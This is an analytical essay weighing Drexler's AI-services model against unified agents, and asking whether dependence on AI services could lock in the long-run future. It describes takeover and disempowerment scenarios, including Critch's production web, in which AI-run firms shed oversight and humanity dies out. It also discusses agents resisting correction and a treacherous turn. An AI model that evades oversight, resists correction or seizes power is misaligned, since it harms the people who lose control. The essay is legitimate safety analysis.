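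The economic argument is partly about speed. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, better software can at most double its speed. To go faster, the firm has to remove the supervisor. Customers also want results more than advice, just as they would rather arrive at their destination than receive directions to it. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but thought the pressure to adopt them would always exist.

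The argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose the hospital wants to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, and every dose above that threshold is toxic. If someone else picks the doses at random, the system needs on the order of 100 results to locate the threshold to within 1% of the range. If the system picks the doses, it can test the middle of the remaining range each time, and the result shows which half contains the threshold. Seven tests are then enough, because they narrow the range to 1/128 of its original size. For a permitted error ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log₂(1/ε).

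That is an idealised case, but Gwern gives many practical ones. An image classifier trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat needs more photos of cats, and it will improve faster if it can select them. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games. It then played against itself, which let it explore positions missing from the records and took it from professional to superhuman strength.

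Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except give an answer, and it then behaves exactly like a tool. The best agent therefore never does worse than the best tool, and does better wherever actions help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and enough time to make up for what it loses while exploring. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train. So the proof applies when resources are plentiful, and a company on a fixed budget might still do better with a tool.

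Gwern's argument has limited force against Drexler, because Drexler's services are not tools in Karnofsky's sense. Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of a sentence to examine, or how long to keep computing, as agency. A service can make such choices too. The toxicity service could choose its own doses and stop when it had found the threshold. Gwern's argument works well against a collection of passive predictors and against requiring a person to approve every step, but it gives no reason to combine all the systems into one agent with an open-ended goal.

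Gwern had argued that agents can improve their own thinking. Shah replied that the collection of services in Drexler's model also gets better at thinking, because some services exist to improve others. He still agreed with Gwern that a unified agent would win, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

Ngo thought an agent would still improve faster than services. An agent with a long-term goal has a reason to become more capable, while services improve only as far as people direct them to, and people are cautious and slow. He also doubted that a set of tightly constrained modules was close to the best design for self-improvement. Shah saw no strong argument either way about the design. He pointed out that people are not especially cautious about today's AI research because they believe it is safe, and they might feel the same about basic research done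 by services. But Ngo's point did make him think it more likely that agents would improve faster.

### Reasons to build an agent anyway

Drexler expected highly capable services to exist before unified agents. Responsible governments and companies could use the time between to build strong defences with those services, which he called "unopposed preparation". Wei Dai asked where this period would come from, since someone could connect the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they were good enough. If a fast builder might take over the world before the defences were ready, that would be a strong motive to build an agent, whatever its commercial value.

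Shah guessed that Drexler would deny the premise. If an agent were not much more capable than the services everyone else had, building one would not let anybody take over the world. Dai found this hard to reconcile with Drexler's long discussion of how to defend against agents. If agents posed no special danger, the police and armed forces that dealt with people using services could deal with agents too.

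The other possible answer is that agents would take much longer to build. Drexler wrote that they were widely thought to require conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services could grow out of ordinary development. Dai did not see why those breakthroughs should come later than the ones that comprehensive services would need. He thought most of Drexler's arguments showed only that agents would not come before services, so agents could still follow almost immediately. Shah suggested that agents might be delayed because the training methods of 2019 produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and it was unclear how to get very long-term planning from them. He agreed that the timing was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

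Shah thought that, with a long enough delay, services could supply worldwide systems that controlled new agents the way governments control most people. Ngo replied that this would take both very powerful services and very good global coordination. He considered both unlikely, partly because people who had lived safely with services would conclude that the warnings about AI had been wrong. Shah put the chance of something along these lines at perhaps 5%, but said he had completely made up the number.

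Dai's objection concerns incentives, but it also depends on capability, because it works only if being first with an agent could bring decisive power. If many rivals have comparable services, being first is worth much less. Money is a more ordinary motive and does not depend on such a lead. Drexler himself describes a system with internet access and the goal of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price will fall and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. He thought it possible or even likely that people would build agents with goals like this. Society gains nothing from such an agent, but its owner might gain a great deal, so Drexler's claim that agents "offer no compelling value" is weakest for profits made at other people's expense.

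Habit might also favour agents. Ngo expected researchers to prefer them even to an equally good alternative, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. Shah thought this argument was weak because the researchers he knew thought about their systems much more concretely. Ngo said he would withdraw the point if most researchers took supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples, as seriously as reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its actions. The success of models that first learn by predicting text has partly met that condition.

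Commercial demand is a better explanation of why companies build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because it makes business sense and their users want it. It also claims that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. Demand for agents is evidence about incentives, but a customer who wants an AI to book a trip or repair a program wants an agent that stops when it has finished, and Drexler's model already includes those. Ngo also expected competition to make human chief executives redundant, which would create demand for agents with much broader goals.

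### What language models changed

In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report section by section in the light of language models. He thought its abstract model fitted the facts quite well, even though the technology had developed very differently from what he had expected. He had predicted that specialised systems would provide specialised services, but a single general technology could translate, summarise documents, answer medical questions and write code. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many jobs.

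Drexler's 2019 argument that a unified agent only seems simpler than a system of services has held up less well than his others from that year. He had said that the phrase "general intelligence" hides the complexity of fitting every ability into one system. Language models suggested how one system could acquire broad abilities without being so complex to build. Drexler wrote that this undercut his argument "significantly (but not decisively)".

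He also wrote that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and he still expected people to develop them. Language models did not reassure him, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people could also act out the worst behaviour people fear from an agent. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer than services, and he attributed their appeal to inertia, a habit of picturing AI as humanlike, and bragging rights.

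Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, thought that general-purpose models changed the economics of CAIS. He had understood Drexler, perhaps wrongly, to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate. That might make sense when training is cheap, but it is extremely wasteful when training a model to perform adequately takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

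In Barnett's invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. A company can instead spend $999 billion on a general model and adapt it to each task for $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | A new model for each task | One general model, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

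Separate models would spread automation slowly, from the most profitable tasks to the least, whereas a shared model would automate almost nothing until someone had paid the first $999 billion, and then almost every task would become affordable at once. How sudden the change is depends on how much of the cost is shared. If the general model and each adaptation cost $500 billion apiece, 100 tasks would cost $50.5 trillion, which is much less than with separate models but would not bring a sudden change. Barnett also noted that generality increases by degrees. He guessed that it would take between five and ten tenfold increases in training computation to go from a model barely able to automate a few valuable tasks to one able to automate almost everything.

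The same costs would concentrate the industry. Barnett expected that only a few firms could supply the leading general models, and that most of the important AI systems would be modified versions of those. A flaw in one base model could then spread through the economy, although a small number of suppliers would also be easier to control. He still expected specialisation, because a large general model costs more to run than a small one. A company would shrink a model that only had to translate, but might keep all the generality of one that did a chief executive's job. He thought Drexler was right to predict millions of AIs instead of one huge system acting as a unit.

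The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed that last point. He said nobody had ever denied that an advanced AI could copy itself, and that the number of copies was irrelevant unless they differed from one another. All copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had the same memories and largely the same values, and he saw no sign of factions among them. Drexler had described a modular world of services that people would combine like products and businesses. Kokotajlo thought the field could have developed that way but had instead produced three big laboratories with three big models. He also thought that the sooner AI began to improve itself rapidly, the more likely this was to happen inside one laboratory rather than across the economy.

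Barnett replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service that did not plot with its other copies to reach long-term goals, and that its values varied somewhat with its instructions. Barnett also argued that general models did not rule out a modular economy, since human workers are general too and still divide their labour. Kokotajlo answered that companies sold these models as services for business reasons, not because of anything in the models' nature, and that the trend was towards agents.

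Kokotajlo's criticism strongly challenges Drexler's expectation of many different systems. It shows less about unified agents, because identical copies can share a flaw, or even a set of values, without working together towards a goal. Kokotajlo agreed that a world with millions of specialised versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, would somewhat resemble Drexler's forecast. He saw no sign that such a world was coming soon, and offered to bet on his view.

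## The case that dependence on services could fix the long-run future

Suppose Drexler is right about the technology, so that services do every task, each stays within its limits, and nobody builds a unified agent. Several researchers argue that such a world could still go wrong permanently, because people might hand over one task after another until they could no longer change course, even if no service ever disobeyed anyone.

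Dependence on services would fix the long-run future only if people became so dependent that they lost influence over their own society, and that loss lasted for centuries. Most writing on dependence is about the loss of influence. The best-known arguments about very long periods concern AI systems with their own goals, so they may not apply to services.

### An ecology of AI systems

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) contrasted a single superintelligent agent with what he called the AI ecology perspective, in which many AI systems exist around the world. Some are agents, while others are more like complex services or corporations. His examples included Drexler's model and the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which machine minds displace biological humans from the economy without a superintelligence taking over at any single moment.

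Dafoe thought people usually look for AI risks in misuse and accidents, where somebody could have prevented the harm shortly before it happened. He compared AI with the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, a new kind of offensive warfare and climate change. He called risks like these structural, because it is hard to blame any one person or group for them or to find a last moment when someone could have stepped in.

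One structural risk is value erosion. Companies that race to build AI may cut corners on safety because safety slows them down. Dafoe argued that the same pressure applies to anything people value that puts competitors at a disadvantage, and he suggested privacy and relative equality as present-day examples. A hospital that insists on a long conversation before every treatment will treat fewer patients than one that does not. In the long run, competition could favour countries, companies and AI systems that give up whatever does not help them compete. In *AI Governance*, a later chapter for an Oxford handbook, Dafoe wrote that humanity could be "pulled towards what is most adaptive", whether or not it is good.

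One objection is that competition has also made people richer and freer. Dafoe accepts that the technologies of the past two centuries have, on balance, been good for workers and liberal institutions. But he replies that this was arguably because those technologies worked best in combination with workers and liberal institutions, which may not be true of future ones. He also thinks global institutions could in principle restrain competition, though great-power rivalry would make this difficult. Competition also erodes a value only if keeping it is a disadvantage, so a hospital could keep having long conversations with patients if they would pay more for them.

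In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2025) assumes that many people and institutions continue to share power, with no dominant agent, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has an insatiable goal. He still finds it plausible that harms such as disinformation, unemployment and concentrated wealth could make one another worse until they destroyed humanity's long-term potential. Bales set out to show only that this possibility deserves study, and he deliberately concentrated on how things might go badly, so his article is not evidence that a world without unified agents would fail.

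### How a service becomes hard to leave

Dependence can develop through a series of steps that are each reasonable. For example, a city office that decides who receives disability benefits might start using an AI service to assess claims because the service is faster than the office's caseworkers and makes fewer mistakes. Most applicants would be better off.

The caseworkers now check the service's results, and over the years they forget how to assess a claim from scratch. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the familiar example of people who can no longer use a map. People can do without a skill that a machine performs better, but only as long as the machine works and its supplier offers acceptable terms. How much skill people actually lose has to be measured.

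People then stop being trained to do the job. The service's first supervisors had learned the work by doing it, but their successors will not have. In a 1983 passage quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automated systems were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. Training can end even before a service exists. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people have less reason to learn a job if they expect a machine to take it over, which it calls anticipatory disinvestment. With fewer trained people, the machine becomes more necessary.

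Meanwhile, other services come to rely on this one. Hospitals and the tax authority connect their own systems to it, and the office sends out decisions in a format that only machines read. Designers may also leave out the controls people would need, as in a car without a steering wheel or an industrial control system without a human interface. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, reports that AI infrastructure and supply chains are difficult and costly to change once they are in place. By then the office could not switch back even if it still had all its caseworkers, because the other systems could not use their decisions.

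The supplier has good reason to defend its position, and it can lobby the city council. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Many applicants would defend the service too, since they now get an answer in a day instead of waiting for months.

The council could still cancel the contract, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access needed to stop a system without having a workable alternative. The council's control depends on whether it could take the task back in practice. The paper adds that this outcome is not inevitable, because fallback capacity would make the system easier to stop.

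Some invented numbers show how the office's bargaining position changes. When it adopts the service, rebuilding its own capacity would cost 5 million. This cost rises by 20% a year as staff leave, training closes and other systems connect to the service. Suppose that the office's own staff would cost as much each year as the service does on its original terms, and that the office would leave only if it could recover the cost of rebuilding within five years. After *t* years,

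cost of rebuilding = 5 × 1.2ᵗ million,

and the supplier can make its terms worse by up to a fifth of that amount each year before the office would gain by leaving.

| Years since adoption | Cost of rebuilding | Worsening the office will tolerate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 5 | 12.4 million | 2.5 million |
| 10 | 31.0 million | 6.2 million |

Worse terms could mean a higher price, slower decisions, or less say over how the service treats borderline claims. If the service had originally saved the office 2 million a year, the office would tolerate 2 million more in every row.

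The result depends heavily on how fast the cost of rebuilding grows. At only 5% a year, the cost would be about 8.1 million after ten years, and the office would tolerate a worsening of at most 1.6 million a year. A rival supplier would also limit how much worse the first could make the deal.

A city that was angry enough, perhaps after a scandal, could pay the 31 million to leave. The example shows how an office could end up in a weak position, but it doesn't show how the world could become unable to change. That would require explaining why people would lose the ability or the desire to pay for leaving.

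### Firms that serve one another

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described how a whole economy might reach that point in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His story begins with software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and companies that do not use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, utilities, materials and robotic manufacturing begin to trade with one another, and eventually they can operate without input from other companies. This network, which Critch calls the production web, sells people abundant goods at very low prices. Most of the companies replace all their human workers, who receive very generous retirement packages.

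In time, even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal cases are hard to bring because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human interests, the factories are well defended and people need them to live. The companies no longer need to keep people happy. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

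In one of Critch's three versions of the story, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. People ask their governments to shut the production web down, but governments can't find a way to do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

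All three versions end the same way because they contain the same competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the person rejoins them, and it does not matter much who walks in front. Likewise, correcting or closing one company would not change where the economy was heading. He therefore wants researchers to work on reducing competitive pressure as well as on making each AI system safe.

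Readers of the post asked why the companies would stop benefiting their owners. A company whose AI does what shareholders want could automate completely, take part in every profitable trade and still pay out the proceeds. Looking after people would cost a very small share of such a rich economy. If food or oxygen became scarce, an AI chief executive loyal to the company's owners would try to secure a supply for them.

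Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he thought companies that ignored human values could quickly outcompete the others early on. In his scenario, a company's board meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its decisions. The board then realises these meetings are slowing the company down, and tells the AI to go ahead without them. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down together, but they never reach an agreement.

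This reply explains how boards might lose oversight. It explains extinction less convincingly, because board members and shareholders, who also need air and water, would have to fail to act even after the danger was obvious.

Critch also describes the companies as loosely "maximizing production", an open-ended goal that no service in Drexler's sense would have. But a company can pursue growth without limit even if every service it buys finishes its job and stops, because the company can always order another job.

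### Losing influence while everything works

Kulveit and colleagues give a more general account of how people could lose influence over institutions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work and so have to provide for them to some extent. That need disappears if AI does the work. The researchers think the need may matter more than deliberate control, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

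Most of the money people receive comes from their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that payment for labour had stayed near 60% of US output for more than a century, and that consumer spending was about 70%. Someone who buys coffee pays with money from their own job, and the purchase helps pay the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it. If AI replaced most of this labour, companies would have less reason to make what people want. People might still grow richer while losing their share of economic influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford basic needs.

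Culture has also depended on people. An idea that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear, because their communities lost out to others. AI systems can now create and spread ideas, so a harmful idea might survive without human followers. People could also find it hard to opt out. If most conversation and entertainment passed through AI, a person who refused to use it might be at as great a disadvantage as someone in court without a lawyer.

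States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, so a government has to avoid antagonising them too much. Political scientists call countries that live mainly on oil revenue rentier states. Their governments depend less on taxing citizens and can act more independently of them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for policing could become even more independent. The comparison is only suggestive, since Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy.

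The researchers answer several objections:

- New technology has usually made people better off. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI could do the complex work too.
- People would notice and stop the process. They reply that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. A booming economy could also hide the loss.
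- Institutions would keep one another in check. They reply that one institution's protection can create dependence on another. If the state gave everyone an income from AI profits, people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

People could also try to keep their influence by owning the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that ownership is not enough when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy, for example, started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

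These replies show that each protection could fail, but not how likely that is. People keep their vote when they stop working, and retired people have considerable political influence in many democracies, although those countries still need other people's work. No country has yet had a state that needs almost nobody's work, so the effect on voting is unknown and the argument rests on inexact historical comparisons.

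The strongest part of the argument against Drexler is that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. Checking whether each service did its task correctly would not reveal the problem. A benefits service could assess every claim correctly while the government depended less and less on the claimants.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) argues that institutions can weaken long before AI replaces most workers. Public agencies often treat a clear, well-argued comment as a sign that its author knows and cares about the subject. If AI helps people send a million such comments, each may be honest and acceptable, but the agency cannot process them all and may misjudge what the public wants. A government that buys a leading AI model also takes on rules its developer built into it,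 which moves some authority from elected officials to a company.

An agency could respond by changing how it consults the public, and a government could buy from several developers. These examples are therefore good evidence that obedient systems can weaken institutions, but not that the damage would be permanent.

### Dependence as a point of failure

In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kim, Lee and colleagues define "AI Lock-In" as excessive reliance that causes people to lose skills, makes them less able to function independently, and leaves society vulnerable if AI systems become unavailable or compromised. They argue that it is already emerging among individuals, in society and at the national level, and that a service failure or a conflict between countries could make its effects much worse.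 Their scenarios range from one person's fading skills to the failure of national infrastructure.

Kim and colleagues want AI safety researchers to study dependence in its own right. They say most safety research has focused on making AI systems produce the outputs people want and on regulating social effects such as unemployment. They call for preparation before dependence becomes entrenched and irreversible.

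Despite its name, AI Lock-In in this sense is closest to dependence, and it would become long-run lock-in only if nothing later undid it. Kim and colleagues worry about services failing, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about almost the opposite, that people will lose influence while the services work well. A sudden failure could be a disaster, but it would give people a strong reason to rebuild their own abilities. They would have no such reason if the services never failed.

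### From decades to centuries

Whole economies have relied on horses, canals and coal and later found something else, which is a good reason to doubt that any dependence will last for centuries. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill answers a general version of this doubt, that the effects of present actions fade over long periods.

MacAskill replies that past change does not guarantee future change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably but always settles into a slot. Rulers in the past died, could not determine their successors' values, and faced rebellions, inventions and foreign enemies. He thinks advanced AI could remove all these sources of change.

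MacAskill relies partly on *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and is much less uncertain afterwards. This definition allows the world to keep changing. MacAskill adds that people with power might be free to change a locked-in society but never do so.

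The central argument of *AGI and Lock-in*, as MacAskill retells it, concerns an artificial general intelligence that enforces a constitution. Suppose that one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. It could take four steps:

1. Build an AI system that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. Give the system power over the machines that do military and police work.
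3. Store copies in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. Reload the original copy from time to time, to check whether the working versions have drifted from their goal as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution. A single country could use the same method within its borders, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty if they could verify each other's AI systems.

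MacAskill adds other ways values could last. Rulers might live indefinitely or copy their minds onto computers. People might design the preferences of the next generation, much of which would probably be AI, or alter their own minds so that they could never abandon a belief. Outside threats could disappear if one country dominated the rest, or if defence became so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. New technology would stop disrupting the existing order once there was little left to invent.

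A group would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to hold power for ten years. It uses those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before anyone had the technology for permanent control.

For this to work, the government's hold on power has to become more secure over time. Suppose it had a 90% chance of surviving each of seven periods, the first lasting 10 years and each later one twice as long as the one before. Its chance of surviving all 1,270 years would be only 48% (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). With a 99% chance for each period, that would rise to 93%. So the argument requires rulers who make very few mistakes, and MacAskill expects superintelligent advisers to help with that.

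MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He assumes a reasonable chance that people will develop artificial general intelligence within his readers' lifetimes and that explosive technological progress will follow. He expects the variance in the possible value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Whether this applies to services without goals

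The system that enforces the constitution closely resembles the unified agent that Drexler's model leaves out, so the argument does not apply directly to that model.

Some of it does apply to services, because developers can release fixed versions that do not learn, which makes it easier to keep a standard unchanged. A service that checks whether new laws fit a constitution could give the same answers in a thousand years. But somebody has to request each check, and people may lose the determination to enforce the constitution even if the service's answers stay the same.

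People could provide that determination. The ageless rulers and carefully designed successors that MacAskill describes would not require AI systems with their own goals. A small group could keep ordering AI services to watch the population, run the police and produce propaganda. The services' obedience would help the group, since human police officers can refuse orders. Dependence on the services would also help because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, citizens have little leverage over a government that does not need their work, taxes or military service.

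This seems the most plausible route from dependence to long-run lock-in, but it also requires a small group to gain power, keep it against rivals and go on wanting it. MacAskill argues that most rulers would have a reason to keep power, because it helps people protect whatever they value. Rulers could still change their minds, unlike an AI system built to enforce one constitution.

Governments could also automate the requests by setting an orchestrator to order a new check every morning, with no person involved and no end date. Each check would be a bounded task, but together they would enforce the constitution indefinitely. Wei Dai imagines a builder in a hurry who makes much the same change by removing the person between a plan and its execution. Drexler's defenders could fairly say that such a government has assembled a unified agent out of services. In that case, the services model protects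 people from this kind of lock-in only if they choose not to assemble such an agent.

Competition could produce lock-in without anyone wanting it, because each company or country keeps ordering whatever services it needs to stay ahead, as in Critch's story. This fits bounded services well, but it is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's reasons for expecting stability. His most stable worlds are ones where one power dominates or conquest has become impossible. Continued rivalry would keep producing new winners, losers and inventions, the sources of change he expects to disappear.

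A competitive world could still be locked in under Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition if it kept changing but people never regained their influence. Anyone arguing that people would never regain it would have to explain why no competitor would ever gain by involving them more, and why the competitors would never agree to limits. Dafoe gives reasons why agreement would be hard but does not think it impossible. Competition might also end with a single winner, which could then make its own values permanent. In that case the lock-in would come from the winner's power, and competition would only have influenced which values won.

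Lost skills are the weakest reason to expect dependence on services to be permanent. If the city's caseworkers had forgotten how to assess claims, the city could use a service to teach their successors. Rebuilding the office would be slow and expensive, but obedient services would help if the people who controlled them allowed it.

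## The case that reliance on services would stay reversible

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI as they have of earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely, but deny that it must therefore become more powerful. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people and organisations decide how much of it to give an AI system.

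If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people would have time to notice that reliance on a service was going wrong, and would still be able to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor did not set out to answer arguments about lock-in.

### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of its use, which may require new habits, laws and forms of organisation. Methods can improve quickly while diffusion takes decades. Electric power, for example, brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

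Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these used statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The failure was easier to discover because doctors were still diagnosing sepsis themselves. After 20 years of relying on such a tool, a hospital might have no independent diagnoses to check it against.

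The evidence on ordinary work is already old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Software development has since changed much faster. Narayanan wrote in a later note that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that they still need software engineers. His example counts against slow adoption as a general rule, though it supports his view that people keep a role after adoption.

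Institutions that are slow to adopt a technology are also slow to leave it. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They use the example to show how long new technology takes to spread, but it equally shows an institution that cannot get rid of an old one. Slow adoption gives people time before they depend on a service, but the same slowness makes it harder to stop relying on the service afterwards.

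### Control without approving every step

If a person has to approve everything an AI system does, most of the benefit of automation disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the organisation to lose to a less careful rival. They prefer methods that engineers already use on other complex systems. Auditors can examine a service from time to time, and monitoring can alert people when it behaves unexpectedly. Designers can give it access only to what it needs and make its actions reversible. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

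"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and overseeing the results, much as factory workers now supervise machines. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, argues in a note that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. That leaves people the work between tasks, which is hard to define. He welcomes this limit on automation because it gives people enough places to intervene.

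A company could save money by removing human oversight that slows its AI down, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting errors would discourage it, because poorly controlled AI would not make business sense. This deterrent works best when the company bears the consequences of its mistakes. They admit that social media turned out differently. When a self-driving car crashes, people know which company to blame, but researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. If a benefits service wrongly refused a claim, the person could appeal, but a gradual change in whom the service treated as deserving would be much harder to notice.

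### Replaceable parts

The services model itself gives a reason to expect reliance to stay reversible. Drexler defines a service by what it does, not how it does it. A city's benefits office that needs a decision and a list of reasons for each claim can therefore use any service that supplies them. It can also test a fixed version of each service before relying on it.

The office could also run two rival services on the same claims. In an invented example, it receives 10,000 claims a month, the only possible decisions are yes and no, and each service gets 3% wrong. If their mistakes are independent, exactly one of them is wrong on

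10,000 × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 582 claims,

and these are the claims on which they disagree. By checking them, caseworkers would find 291 of the first service's 300 mistakes and miss only the nine that both services made. The office would have to pay for two services, but its caseworkers would stay in practice and it would have a replacement ready.

Drexler applies the same thinking to long-term plans. AI safety researchers worry about corrigibility, or whether an AI system will let people correct it or shut it down. An agent with a goal for the distant future has a reason to resist correction, which could prevent it from reaching that goal. In AI Prospects, Drexler writes that this problem "doesn't arise when plans include plans for revising plans". The city could order a benefits scheme that includes a review after three years, a trial of a rival service and money to retrain caseworkers, so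 that changing the scheme would be part of carrying it out. Drexler also wants systems with opposing roles to criticise and monitor one another, so that safety does not depend on any single component.

All this makes correction possible in principle, but a city that has already lost its own staff may learn from the review only that it can't stop relying on the service.

### Many small steps by many suppliers

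The city can replace a service only if someone else offers a similar one. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, 2019), a response to Drexler's report, the economist Robin Hanson gave reasons to expect many suppliers. He had long argued that innovation is rarely "lumpy", or concentrated in a few huge advances, so one small system is unlikely to improve itself suddenly and leave all the others behind. He saw Drexler as arguing similarly that if work divides into many narrow services, often from separate firms, no single service has a job broad enough to endanger the world.

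Hanson compared the fear of one dominant AI to Marx and Engels's prediction that a few giant firms would run the economy. Economists explain the size of firms partly by the choice between making something and buying it. A firm tends to make what it must coordinate closely with its main decisions, or what it could not easily specify in a contract. Otherwise, buying from a smaller firm is usually more efficient. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were repeating an old mistake, since people had also overestimated how easy it would be to build huge firms and large programs without internal structure.

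AI could change the conditions behind this comparison. Firms are limited in size partly because managers at the centre do not know what people on the spot know. An AI system that recorded and analysed this knowledge would make central control more efficient. The cost of training a leading model also favours a few large suppliers, as Matthew Barnett's example showed.

Hanson also expected people to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). In the same interview, he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks far too long. Progress could still come in small steps, but warning signs are less useful if those steps come quickly.

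### One agent compared with many services

A unified agent with a fixed goal and more power than everyone else combined could lock in the future by itself. The single mistake of letting it reach that position would be enough. The agent would then have its own reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, and nobody would be strong enough to overrule it. It might also give no warning, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

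A bounded service has no goals beyond its task, so something else would have to keep a world of rival services locked in, such as the difficulty of leaving, pressure from competitors, or the influence of people who profit from the services. Any of these can weaken. A government can decide to leave despite the difficulty, and competitors can agree on limits. One country can also go back to human caseworkers, and others can copy it if the change works. Lock-in through services therefore requires many separate decision-makers to fail in the same way for generations.

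This is a good reason to think that a world of services would be easier to change than one under a dominant agent. But the argument depends on there being many decision-makers, which having many services does not guarantee. Drexler says that accelerating progress could strongly centralise AI capabilities. If one government controlled a thousand services, it could give them all the same orders. Gradual lock-in is also harder to organise against than an agent's attempt to seize power. Nearly everyone would have a reason to resist such an attempt if they saw it coming, whereas a society might never reach a day when its dependence on services obviously had to stop.

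### What replacement does not solve

Competition between suppliers can get a city better terms, but the city will still need a benefits service.

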